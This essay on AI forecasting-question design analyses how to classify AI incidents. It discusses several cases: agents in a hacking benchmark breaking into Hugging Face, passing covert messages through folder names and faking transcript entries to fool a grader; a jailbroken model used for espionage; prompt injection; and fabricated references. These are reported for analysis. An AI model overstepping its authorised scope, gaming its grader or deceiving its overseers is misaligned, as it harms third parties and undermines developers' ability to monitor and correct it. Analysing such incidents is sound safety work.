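OpenAI met it within a month of the paper by McCaslin and colleagues, which was released on 12 August 2024. On 12 September, OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) reported on a test of a new model, o1-preview, with about 100,000 artificial prompts. Another model, GPT-4o, monitored o1-preview's written reasoning and answers, and flagged 811 responses (0.8%) as "deceptive". In 389 of these, the reasoning contained some evidence that o1-preview knew its answer was wrong. This happened mainly when a prompt asked for references that the model couldn't look up.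 When asked for more references about brownies, for example, o1-preview reasoned that it couldn't retrieve real web addresses and should produce plausible ones. Another 183 flagged responses were unintentional errors, and 18 were overconfident. The other 221 were flagged for relatively harmless reasons, such as an answer that had been cut off.

ZD30 lists "deceptive" behaviour as enough by itself, so the answer should have been YES from that day. This holds even though about half of the flagged responses were not deliberate, and OpenAI's monitor found no case in which the model tried to deceive anyone except to satisfy a request. The model also misrepresented links to brownie recipes, not its goals, and very few people would change their view on human extinction because of that.

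Later reports fit the third route better. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the security think tank IST, quotes Anthropic's statement that reckless and deceptive behaviours "do not appear to be completely absent" from the final version of that model. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards. Twenty-five of the 44 involved some deception as well as overreach, METR's word for knowingly going beyond the intended scope.

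Under the first route, it matters whom the AI deceived. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's disclosure of what happened in its July test, describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The Record quotes the institute as seeing signs of "potentially deceptive behaviors", which is very close to "may have acted deceptively". But the clearest deception was the fake online identities that Axios mentions, which were meant to deceive outsiders, not Anthropic or the institute.

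The companies' own inquiries don't settle the question of intent either. Anthropic found that its models never attempted to conceal evidence of their actions in its security exercises, though it had weak evidence that some of Mythos 5's statements didn't match its internal state. OpenAI's agents encoded messages to one another in directory names, which might have been passive concealment or just the only channel they could find.

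McCaslin and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties in another question, ZA50, by asking about behaviour. It resolves YES if, by 2050, developers have to try to disable or destroy an AI, at a cost of more than $5 million, after it does things like hack, infiltrate key systems or acquire significant resources. Someone would still have to decide whether OpenAI's quarantine of its main model's weights after the Hugging Face incident counts as disabling the model, and how much the quarantine cost, but company records could answer those questions.

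### The blackout under strict and loose texts

ProjectVictory's option is the strictest of these texts, followed by the million-death market. The 2029 market and ZD30 are the loosest. The table leaves out the different damage thresholds and ZD30's third route, which would make every answer in the ZD30 column YES. Its answers are for cases where the agent runs on a leading laboratory's newest model, the grid company investigates, and the company had no warning unless the row mentions one.

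| The blackout | Category | ProjectVictory's option | Million-death market | 2029 market | ZD30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee orders it and the agent obeys | Misuse | NO | NO | Unclear | NO, unless the agent hid the order |
| An outsider hides instructions in a weather bulletin | Misuse | NO | Probably NO | Unclear | NO, unless the agent hid its actions |
| The agent switches off a safety monitor | Misalignment | NO | YES | YES | Probably YES |
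| It does so after the company was warned that it might | Misalignment | NO | NO | YES | Probably YES |
| The agent misreads a sensor | Error | NO | Probably YES | Probably YES | Probably NO |
| An employee orders a short cut and the agent locks out the engineers | Both | Probably NO | Unclear | YES | Probably YES |

ProjectVictory's column has no YES, although three of the rows involve misalignment. The lockout comes closest, since the agent clearly meant to keep the engineers out, but it did so to finish a job someone had given it. The million-death market is strict in a less useful way, because it probably counts the misread sensor and excludes the agent the company had been warned about.

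ZD30 can resolve YES in a case of pure misuse. If the employee tells the agent to keep the order secret, an obedient agent will conceal its actions from the company that deployed it. The laboratory did not intend the blackout, and the inquiry would truthfully report that the agent may have deceived its deployer.

### The cost of asking for too much proof or too little

Suppose 100 serious AI incidents occur, and 20 of them are due to misalignment. A strict resolver never wrongly resolves a question YES, but finds adequate proof in only one of the 20. The other 19 resolve NO, and from outside they look like the 80 that didn't involve misalignment. A loose resolver correctly resolves 19 of the 20 YES, but also resolves half of the other 80 YES, so only about a third of its 59 YES answers are correct.

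McCaslin and colleagues' measure of how informative a question is can be used to compare such texts. A question's "value of information" (VOI) is how much its answer should be expected to move a forecaster's probability of some ultimate event U, which in their study is human extinction caused by AI by 2100:

VOI = P(YES) × D[P(U | YES), P(U)] + P(NO) × D[P(U | NO), P(U)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the answer leaves the forecast unchanged and grows as the new forecast moves away from the old one. The VOI is then divided by its maximum, the value of an answer that would settle U.

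Suppose a forecaster starts at 17%, the average among the study's experts, and considers three invented questions. The first is strict. It has a 1% chance of YES, and a YES would raise the forecast to 50%. It scores only about 0.6% of the maximum because a YES is so unlikely. The second is loose. It has a 99% chance of YES, which would barely change the forecast, while a NO would lower it to 5%. It scores about 0.15%. The third has a 30% chance of YES and scores about 5%, even though a YES would raise the forecast only to 30%.

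To fall in that middle range, a question needs a standard of proof that real evidence can sometimes meet. A writer could take the balance-of-evidence standard from the Manifold market on AI agents that damage major companies and apply it to whether an agent knew it was overstepping its task, without asking about malice.

METR instead scores each incident for overreach and for deception, in four tiers based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers agents that stayed within their task, and the highest covers resistance to an active investigation or shutdown. In five of its 44 incidents, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent in the set effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence from the logs. A question could require an incident in a particular tier, which would exclude the brownie links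 without anyone having to prove malice.

METR also excludes tests designed to elicit misaligned behaviour, and a question writer should probably do the same. Otherwise a simulation could settle the question, such as one of those Anthropic (2026) ran to look for misalignment in models from six developers. The scale still depends on whether an agent overreached "knowingly". Claude Opus 4.7 places each incident within its tier, often from a brief public description, and METR acknowledges that such limited information makes grading harder.

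## The 2025 espionage campaign run through a jailbroken model

Toews excluded one hacking campaign because people had set its goals, but the case is harder to classify than that. The hackers used a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, so Claude did what its users wanted against Anthropic's wishes. Whether the campaign counts under a question about AI systems that act "against their operators" might therefore depend on whether the operators are the users or Anthropic.

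Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic noticed it in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days working out its extent while banning accounts and notifying victims. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

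The hackers ran groups of Claude agents, which Anthropic estimates did 80–90% of the tactical work, such as finding weaknesses, attacking them and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords to get further in, and what data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and giving the approval it needed to attack. Claude therefore did at least 86% of that job, measured by time.

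The hackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping to test defences. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. Nobody wanted this, and the hackers had to check everything it reported. Anthropic calls it hallucination, which would make it an error rather than misalignment. If Claude knew the passwords were useless and reported them anyway to look successful, that would be a minor case of misalignment, though the campaign as a whole would still be misuse.

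### Doubts about how much the AI did

Outside experts soon questioned Anthropic's account. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reported that they thought the company had probably exaggerated the AI's independence and played down the human role. According to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, researchers had found that agents couldn't yet do multi-step tasks without human input and were little better at automating attacks than tools that had existed for decades. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China does not support hacking.

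Other critics complained that they couldn't check the story. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who objected that Anthropic had not given defenders a single indicator of compromise, a technical trace they could look for in their own systems. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were playing him, meaning that AI companies exaggerate dangers to get rules that favour them.

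The critics' complaint about evidence is fair, since Anthropic had the logs and a commercial interest in how capable Claude looked. But they mostly doubt how much Claude did. If they are right, people did more of the work, which strengthens the case for calling the campaign misuse. The classification also doesn't depend on whether those people worked for China.

The argument that agents weren't capable enough is also weaker now. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an operation in which Google's analysts believe no human took part at any stage of the intrusion. But Google reported it a year after Anthropic's report, so it can't confirm Anthropic's figure for 2025.

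### Later campaigns with better records

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives outsiders more to check. Its main espionage case is a Russian-speaking group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records from one North African government body. People set the targets and reviewed what the AI agents stole. Otherwise, they intervened mostly to adjust the agents' written instructions. When a security product detected the group's malware, agents rewrote the malware automatically.

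Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, says that security experts largely applauded Anthropic's report, which does include indicators of compromise. Microsoft had also described one of the group's methods in July, two months before Anthropic published it.

The best record of who gave the orders comes from a different campaign, because outsiders found the attacker's instructions to the agent. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that an agent running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek attacked a telecoms provider and 13 organisations hosted on its systems. The attacker left a working directory open to the internet, where the security firm Malbear Labs found more than 70 session transcripts. The attacker's messages were brief. Some named a part of the network to attack, put three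 machines off limits or followed up on the agent's list of weaknesses, and others said little more than "Go on" or "Stop". When the provider's defences blocked the agent, it changed its approach without asking.

The transcripts are much weaker evidence of damage. The claim that the agent reached millions of patient records came from the agent itself, and the 2025 campaign showed how unreliable such claims can be.

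People ordered all of these attacks, but Eterevsky's test of who planned the harm gives different answers for them, leaving aside its damage threshold. The 2025 campaign would probably be a NO, since people picked the targets and approved the major steps, though there is some doubt because Claude did far more than a research assistant would. The telecoms attack is closer to a YES, since the human named a target and left nearly everything else to the agent. The operation Google described is the clearest YES, because it used a system that watched for newly repaired flaws in widely used software, worked out how to exploit them and attacked automatically.

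If a rule excludes harm intended by a human, the question resolves NO in every case. The resolver also doesn't have to settle the argument about Anthropic's percentages, because the resolution is the same whether Claude did 90% of the work or 40%.

The gap between the two rules is likely to widen. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a tracker of published reports, lists 289 attacks since 2023 in which attackers used AI or credibly seem to have done so. It classes the AI as running the attack alone or semi-autonomously in none of the 27 attacks from 2024, 13 of the 80 from 2025 (16%) and 79 of the 177 from 2026 up to mid-November (45%). Some of the rise may reflect what security firms choose to write about, and only 57 of the 289 attacks have reports from two or more independent publishers. If the trend is real, AI agents following criminals' instructions are already making a YES under the planning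 test more likely.

### Whether a jailbroken model is misaligned

The simplest view is that a jailbreak is misuse because a person chose the harm. The hackers wanted the data, picked the victims and lied to get help. A locksmith who opens a door for a burglar posing as the owner hasn't joined the burglary. Anthropic also responded to the campaign as misuse, by banning the accounts and expanding its systems for detecting attacks.

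This was arguably an alignment failure as well, because a well-aligned model would have refused. Anthropic had trained Claude extensively to avoid harmful behaviour, but the training didn't prevent this. Claude could have asked for proof that the work was authorised. It also sorted stolen information by its intelligence value, which seems odd in a test of someone's defences, and a careful human tester might have stopped to ask why. However, Anthropic says that Claude didn't have access to the broader malicious context. If Claude believed the lie that it was testing defences, it was wrong about the facts and may have had good aims.

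It is also hard to know what "would have refused" means in practice. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a Chinese-speaking hacker who ran attacks with a DeepSeek model. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), a summary from the university's security centre, says that the hacker had also set up coding tools from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards refused requests that broke its policies, and it eventually disabled a linked account. This shows that a provider can stop such a person, but not that OpenAI's model was better aligned, because a filter or an account ban can stop an attack even if the model would have complied. Anthropic's model provides no comparison, since Unit 42 found that the hacker had used Claude Code only to test connections and settings.

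Treating every successful jailbreak as misalignment would make careless laboratories look better than careful ones. Suppose two laboratories release equally capable models, but only one trains its model to refuse hacking requests. The same criminal then uses each model to rob the same bank. Only the first robbery would count as misalignment, because only the model trained to refuse has acted against its developer's wishes.

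If misalignment means an action that neither the developer, the operator nor the user wanted, the 2025 break-ins were only misuse, because the users wanted them. That classification seems better for a question about AI systems acting against the people who run them. Whether developers can train models to reliably refuse criminals is also worth forecasting, but in a separate question.

### Whose wishes the question means

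A question that uses a phrase like "against its operators" can't be resolved for the 2025 campaign unless "operators" is defined. Claude acted against its operators if they include its developer, Anthropic, but not if they are the users, whom it served. If the operator is the company that deployed the model, the answer is less clear. The hackers are the natural choice because they built the framework that ran Claude. But inside it they used Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, and Anthropic could cut off their access at any time, so a resolver could reasonably say that Anthropic had deployed the model too.

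Defining the operator as the account holder doesn't help much. Anthropic describes a hacktivist campaign that ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model. The keys' owners didn't want the attacks, so under this definition the theft would turn ordinary misuse into an AI acting against its operator, even though the model behaved the same way.

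The better choice is whoever set up the agent and gave it its task, with or without permission. The text should state whether breaking the developer's rules is enough by itself for a YES. If it isn't, most jailbreaks won't count. The text should also state whether the AI must have known it was doing something it shouldn't, because otherwise a model that is deceived counts the same as one that recognizes the deception and continues.

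### A chatbot, a hijacked agent and a retrained model

In January 2025 a man who had used ChatGPT in his planning blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. An ordinary chatbot answered his questions and he did everything else, so this is misuse, and the planning test gives a clear NO. Even the view that a well-aligned model would have refused may not apply here, because such a model would probably answer a question that looks harmless and that any search engine would answer.

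The bombing came up in the comments on ProjectVictory's Manifold market about AI incidents in 2025. WilliamGunn asked whether it counted as misuse that led to a death. ProjectVictory agreed that it could be an AI safety incident but didn't think it fitted any of the existing options, so they added one for another deadly crime planned with a language model. Traders put that option at 66%. ProjectVictory didn't require proof that a crime would have been impossible without AI, because that would take too much speculation. Eterevsky's market does require the AI to have made the difference, so the two markets could resolve differently on the same bombing.

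In a prompt injection, the person instructing the model is not its operator. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who hid instructions in an AI vendor's automated evaluation sandbox. The instructions caused the sandbox to reveal its credentials, including the vendor's keys to several AI providers. The criminal then used the vendor's own AI access to keep attacking it. A follow-on campaign targeted roughly 30 AI companies in about four days.

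As with the doctored weather bulletin, both categories could apply, since the AI followed an outsider's orders and harmed the company that ran it. If a question counts any AI acting against its operator but excludes human-directed harm, this case would meet both the main rule and the exclusion. The exclusion should take priority if the question is about misalignment, unless logs show that the system recognised the instructions as an outsider's and followed them anyway. The question should also define "a person" to include outsiders, because if it mentions only misuse by users, someone could argue that a hijacker was never a user.

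With retraining, the human's choice comes earlier. Suppose someone takes a model with downloadable weights, trains it to pursue blackouts as a goal and connects it to a power grid. If it then causes a blackout without further orders, that is misuse, because a person gave it the goal on purpose. A question about AI systems that "autonomously pursue harmful goals" would still seem to count it. The original laboratory may be horrified, but whoever retrains a model also becomes its developer, and this model did what that person intended. To establish this, the resolver would need training records or a comparison with the original model, and either may be hard to get from a criminal.

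The system in Otto's article is fairly close to this case. People built it for attacks, and it found and exploited flaws unattended. But it linked several agents running on frontier and locally hosted models, so its harmful purpose could lie entirely in the surrounding software. A rule that excludes models "trained to cause harm" should therefore also cover systems built to cause harm.

| Case | Against its developer? | Against whoever deployed it? | Against its user? |
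|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 espionage campaign | Yes | No, if that means the hackers | No |
| Cybertruck bombing | Only if the answers broke OpenAI's rules | The same, since OpenAI also deploys ChatGPT | No |
| Prompt injection at the AI vendor | Probably | Yes | Yes, if the vendor set the task |
| Model retrained to cause blackouts | Yes for the first developer, no for the retrainer | No | No |

### An order that the agent exceeds

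All of these cases are easier than one in which an agent receives a harmful order and then does far more than it was told to do. The DeepSeek attacks that Unit 42 studied may be an example. According to UT Austin RSOC, the hacker sent the agent one instruction over the messaging app Telegram. The agent decided that its first targets were unpromising, surveyed ten families of software products and picked a new one. It tried more than 460 targets in all but broke into none by itself. The hacker attacked the three confirmed victims by hand.

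Nobody told the agent to switch targets, but whether it exceeded its orders depends on what they were. It did if the instruction named one product, but not if the instruction was to find vulnerable systems and break into them. The agent also opened its home directory to the internet and exposed the whole operation, which is how the researchers got its logs. The hacker can't have wanted that, but the agent probably did it by mistake.

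The evidence is better when the operator sets an explicit limit that a resolver can compare with the logs. In the telecoms attack, the human operator had put three machines off limits. If the agent had knowingly attacked one of them, it would have acted against its own user, and that step would have been misaligned even though the rest of the campaign was misuse.

Many criminals won't set limits for the agent, so the resolver has to guess what they would have accepted. A thief who asks for a hospital's billing records probably doesn't want the intensive care unit to lose power, though a terrorist might welcome it. Their later statements don't help much, since a thief facing murder charges has every reason to blame the agent, and a terrorist group may claim deaths it never planned.

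A simple misuse exclusion also fails here. Suppose the thief's agent realises the hospital's staff are about to shut it out and disables the whole network to stop them. A hundred patients die. A rule that excludes any agent deployed with intent to cause damage would exclude all the deaths, because the thief intended some damage. The planning test would probably count them, since the agent alone chose to disable the network, but it would also count a massacre that an obedient agent planned on request. To count the hospital deaths but not the massacre, the exclusion must cover only the kind and scale of harm that the person ordered or knowingly accepted.

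## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had given hacking exercises to do in a closed environment broke into Hugging Face, a real company, to get a better result. Nobody had ordered them to do harm. OpenAI was their developer, operator and user, so there is no doubt about whose wishes count, unlike in the 2025 espionage campaign.

### How an exercise turned into an attack

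The exercises came from ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether an AI can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. In each task, the agent has to use one specified weakness to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure the most they could do. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

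*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the programs can't be attacked through the specified weakness. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI let them study its records of the incident. OpenAI found 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. These were 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had built for themselves. The 93% is a share of tasks, not messages, so it doesn't show how much discussion each task received.

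The board began on 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task asked other agents for help. It had noticed that it could create folders on a server that supplied software to all the agents, and that the others could read the folders' names. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public.

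Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. However, they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a grader would also check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. They wanted to know how the grader worked and how to fool it, so they went looking for clues in what they hoped were relevant private files on Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet. By the next day agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In its technical report, OpenAI says that the agents did this on 41 servers and also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

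The agents gained nothing from the attack, because OpenAI's version of the grader never checked how an agent had obtained its flag. They could have got full marks by handing in the flags they had already calculated.

Some of the agents had also stopped working on their own tasks. One agent assigned hundreds of jobs to others, and its helpers recruited agents for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own results. One recruit worried about wasting its very large remaining budget, but the others persuaded it. OpenAI had asked each agent to solve one task alone, so excessive zeal for that task can't explain everything they did. They had also adopted the aims of a group that OpenAI didn't know existed, though OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate in other settings, and that training may have influenced their behavior here.

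### Misaligned, set up to fail, or rogue

OpenAI describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", and in the technical report it calls them unintended and a "byproduct" of the models' attempts to solve the tests. OpenAI has an obvious reason to stress that nobody told the agents to break into another company, but the findings of Wijk and colleagues support it on this point. All or nearly all of the agents had started with ordinary ExploitGym tasks, and their instructions told them to use only the specified weakness.

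Some people objected that the AI had only done what it was told. Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* that misalignment was always going to look like this. He compares the agents to the "paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical AI that carries out a harmless order to make as many paperclips as possible by turning the whole world into paperclips, killing everyone. Alexander wrote this before the detailed reports came out, and assumed that the prompt hadn't mentioned hacking other companies. The agents had been told to use only one weakness, which makes the argument a little stronger, because they broke an explicit rule as well as an unspoken one.

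Others put more weight on the circumstances. The agents were taking a hacking test, which would naturally prompt them to hack, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards and failed to seal the test environment. Alexander lists these as mitigating factors. Christopher Whyte, who teaches homeland security at Virginia Commonwealth University, played down the event soon after OpenAI announced it and said its significance depended partly on whether a model had hacked a company on its own. The records published in August mostly confirm that this happened, since they show agents choosing Hugging Face as a target and organising the attack among themselves.

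A more specific complaint is that the test was faulty. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, David Spies criticises ExploitGym's creators for leaving unintended solutions in the tasks and asking a model to judge afterwards whether an agent had used the right one. Alexander takes this to mean that when an AI sees two solutions, it has to guess which will count and may prefer to steal the answer key. This explanation doesn't fit the July events very well, because OpenAI's instructions limited the agents to exploiting a specific weakness, and the agents knew that the flags they had calculated didn't come from it.

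The impossible tasks are a better reason to blame the test. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the models concluded that some tasks couldn't be solved, and this seems to have motivated them to cheat. OpenAI had also trained the main model to be highly persistent. Still, being given impossible tasks did not authorize the models to break into Hugging Face.

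OpenAI later tested how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, which were missing during the intrusion, could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. The attack might well not have happened with these safeguards in place. But removing safeguards is not the same as ordering an attack, so this is evidence about OpenAI's precautions and doesn't make the incident misuse.

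Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, suspected that OpenAI hadn't applied any alignment training to some of the models, so he warned against treating the incident as proof that current alignment techniques don't work, as many people were doing. Wijk and colleagues later established that neither model was a "helpful-only" version, meaning one trained to comply with any request, but OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained the main one. Shlegeris's warning is a good reason not to generalise from this case to all aligned models. It doesn't affect the classification, since a model with no alignment training can still be misaligned.

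The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes the incident as goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that works in training but leads to unwanted behaviour in a new setting. This explanation fits the message board, which OpenAI thinks grew out of training in authorised teamwork. It fits the cheating less well, because OpenAI found that one of the main model's training runs had directly rewarded elaborate cheating. Either way, the agents did things OpenAI didn't want.

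The title of Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* is fair to OpenAI, which didn't mean to hack anyone, but the word "accidentally" could lead someone who read only the title to classify the incident as an error. The text treats it as a case of AIs independently taking offensive action. The agents did make one large error, about the grader, which explains why they kept going after they had the flags but not why they broke into a company they knew was off limits.

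People also disagree about whether the agents went "rogue". Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the word fits if it means only that the agents went well past what OpenAI wanted, not that they had formed malicious aims. Alexander reports that the economist Samuel Hammond defines the term more narrowly, distinguishing an AI that merely misbehaves, as in this incident, from a true rogue AI that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control.

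The evidence mostly supports Hammond's milder label. The agents used other companies' computers to launch attacks and store data, but the models still ran on OpenAI's machines. The agents often tried to get past automated security checks, but Wijk and colleagues found very little written reasoning about hiding from people. When Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials, one agent simply told the board that a login no longer worked. The case would look more serious if the agents had copied a model to computers that OpenAI didn't control. Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027* covers whether anyone will confirm that the agents took any of OpenAI's model weights, and its forecast in September 2026 was 7%, from 14 forecasters.

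Hammond's distinction is about severity and can't replace the distinction between misalignment and misuse. A question that counts only rogue AIs in Hammond's sense would exclude the Hugging Face attack even if it had killed a thousand people.

### What the written reasoning can prove

What the agents wrote before they acted is the best evidence that they did not simply make a mistake. One noted that the user had authorised an attack on the exercise's target server but not on Hugging Face. Another recognised that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues checked between 10 and 30 transcripts for this kind of awareness and found it often. They saw no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task.

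This shows that some agents knew they were out of bounds, but the sample is too small to estimate how many of the 700 did. Most question texts don't require an estimate. If a few agents that led the attack knew what they were doing, the ignorance of others wouldn't make the whole attack an error.

More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack joined in, but a few refused. One read about the break-in on the board, called it "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." These refusals help a resolver because they show that agents could read the same messages, recognise the limit and decline to join.

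The hardest agent to classify planned to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, writing that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. It may have made an honest mistake about who could give it permission, much like an agent that obeys instructions hidden in a weather bulletin. But this instruction came from another AI, so no person directed the harm.

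Resolvers also have to consider that the agents falsified some of their own records. They found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one test, an agent seemed to tell the computer to print "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST" as the result. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts with faked entries, about 7% of the roughly 1,300 they had. All the fakes they found were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. An earlier scan for deception had missed the practice.

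The fakes affect the record of what the agents did more than the record of what they thought. Wijk and colleagues searched for agents that planned to doctor their written reasoning and found none. The agents wrote out their plans to doctor the rest of the transcript, although a grader with the full transcript could have read those plans. Other records also support the account of the main events. The message board was stored separately, and Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of OpenAI's server.

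An admission is also better evidence than an excuse, for models as for people. In Anthropic's 2026 incidents, the models wrote that they were in a simulation, a convenient belief because it excused the attack. The OpenAI agents wrote that they had no permission, which they would probably have left out if they had been writing to impress a grader. Even so, a model's written reasoning may not be what drove its behaviour.

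The evidence about motive is less certain. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour labeled 97 as interested in the grader's code or information about it, 89 as looking for solutions or records of other runs, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. An agent could have several motives. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and noticed that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them. Such agents may have joined mainly because others had.

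The agents' reasoning contains almost no evidence that they wanted to hurt Hugging Face, and slightly more that they were willing to deceive people. One agent described a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code as temporary diagnostics, apparently to make it look harmless. But whenever agents gave a reason for wanting to falsify transcripts, it was to fool the automated grader. None of them tried to warn a human about the attack, and only three to six seem to have considered doing so.

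These negative findings are weaker than the admissions. An admission proves something as soon as one person reads it in context, but showing that no agent planned to deceive OpenAI's staff would require a reliable search of every transcript. Many transcripts were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long, so Wijk and colleagues had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that carried out the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they worried that its summaries were too charitable. They also couldn't question the main model, because OpenAI had blocked access to it even for its own researchers.

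A resolver can therefore be fairly confident that leading agents knowingly went beyond their task to get a better result. This counts as misalignment if the criteria require an unwanted aim or step, but not if they require malice.

### The incident under each question's test

The table applies the tests from the earlier questions, ignoring their deadlines and thresholds for damage or cost.

| Question | Result | Deciding point |
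|---|---|---|
| Eterevsky's market | YES | The agents planned the attack themselves |
| Carlini's question | Unclear | Whether OpenAI's carelessness makes it the one at fault |
| Loss-of-control market for 2026 | YES | The developers didn't intend the behaviour |
| 2029 "rogue AI" market | Probably YES | Nobody deliberately trained the models to do harm |
| Million-death market | Unclear | Some OpenAI staff had seen earlier warnings |
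| Metaculus' malfunction question | Probably NO | OpenAI didn't run its usual monitors |
| ProjectVictory's option | NO | There is no proof of malice |
| Toews' prediction | Probably YES | The agents acted against their user's intentions |
| ZD30 | YES | Earlier reports of deception already met its third route |
| ZA50 | Probably YES | OpenAI shut the main model down after it hacked other systems |
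| Market on damage to a major company | YES for OpenAI, probably NO for Hugging Face | Whose insiders started the agents |

None of the misuse exclusions applies. OpenAI did tell the agents to hack, but only the exercise's target. An exclusion that covers the "kind" of harm a person ordered should therefore also mention the target. Otherwise, someone could argue that it covers this intrusion because OpenAI ordered hacking.

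The results are less clear when a text's criteria depend on human fault. Carlini clearly counts harm from AI work that no human reviewed, which points to YES. But OpenAI could have prevented the attack, and a resolver might therefore blame the company. Criminal law may not help settle this. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins noted that the offence requires knowingly hacking someone, and that OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. A court that acquitted OpenAI for this reason would have ruled on what the company knew without deciding anything about the agents.

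The million-death market excludes harm if the operators knew of the risk and ignored it. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were already using a message board and trying to reach other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not understand the message board's significance at the time. Applying the exclusion therefore depends on whether "the operators" means the company, its leaders or the staff who saw the alert.

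Later incidents will be even less likely to meet that criterion, because Google, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar break-ins by their own models during tests, according to the software developer Willison (2026).

Metaculus' malfunction question has an exclusion for negligent monitoring, which describes this incident almost exactly. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The question would therefore probably resolve NO, even though OpenAI itself calls the incident misaligned.

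Manifold's loss-of-control market excludes systems that were "operating as designed". This exclusion is easier to deal with, because OpenAI has called the agents' actions unintended, and that should be enough for a YES. A determined trader could still argue that OpenAI wanted a persistent model that could collaborate and got one, so the design worked.

Manifold's market on damage to a major company requires that the damage come from an agent that "company insiders" activated without meaning to damage the company. OpenAI's staff were not Hugging Face insiders, so the intrusion into Hugging Face, the most famous part of the incident, probably doesn't count. But the same test agents also compromised OpenAI's own research systems, and OpenAI had to rebuild a cluster of computers, which fits the market's wording well.

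The faked transcript entries are much better evidence for ZD30's first route, deceiving developers or deployers, than the messages in folder names. OpenAI uses its grading program to find out what its models can do, so a model that fools the grader also misleads OpenAI about the model's abilities. A strict resolver could object that the agents wanted to fool the program, not OpenAI's staff, but this seems too narrow.

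Questions about unauthorised access avoid most of these arguments. Manifold's *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access*, which copies a Metaculus question, defines "independently" as "without human guidance". The incident fits that wording. In April 2025, traders had put the chance at 88%. Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) covers access outside an AI's "designated environment", which also describes the attack. In November 2025, its forecasters estimated November 2028. Neither question requires a resolver to decide what the AI wanted, so an agent that entered the wrong system by mistake might also count.

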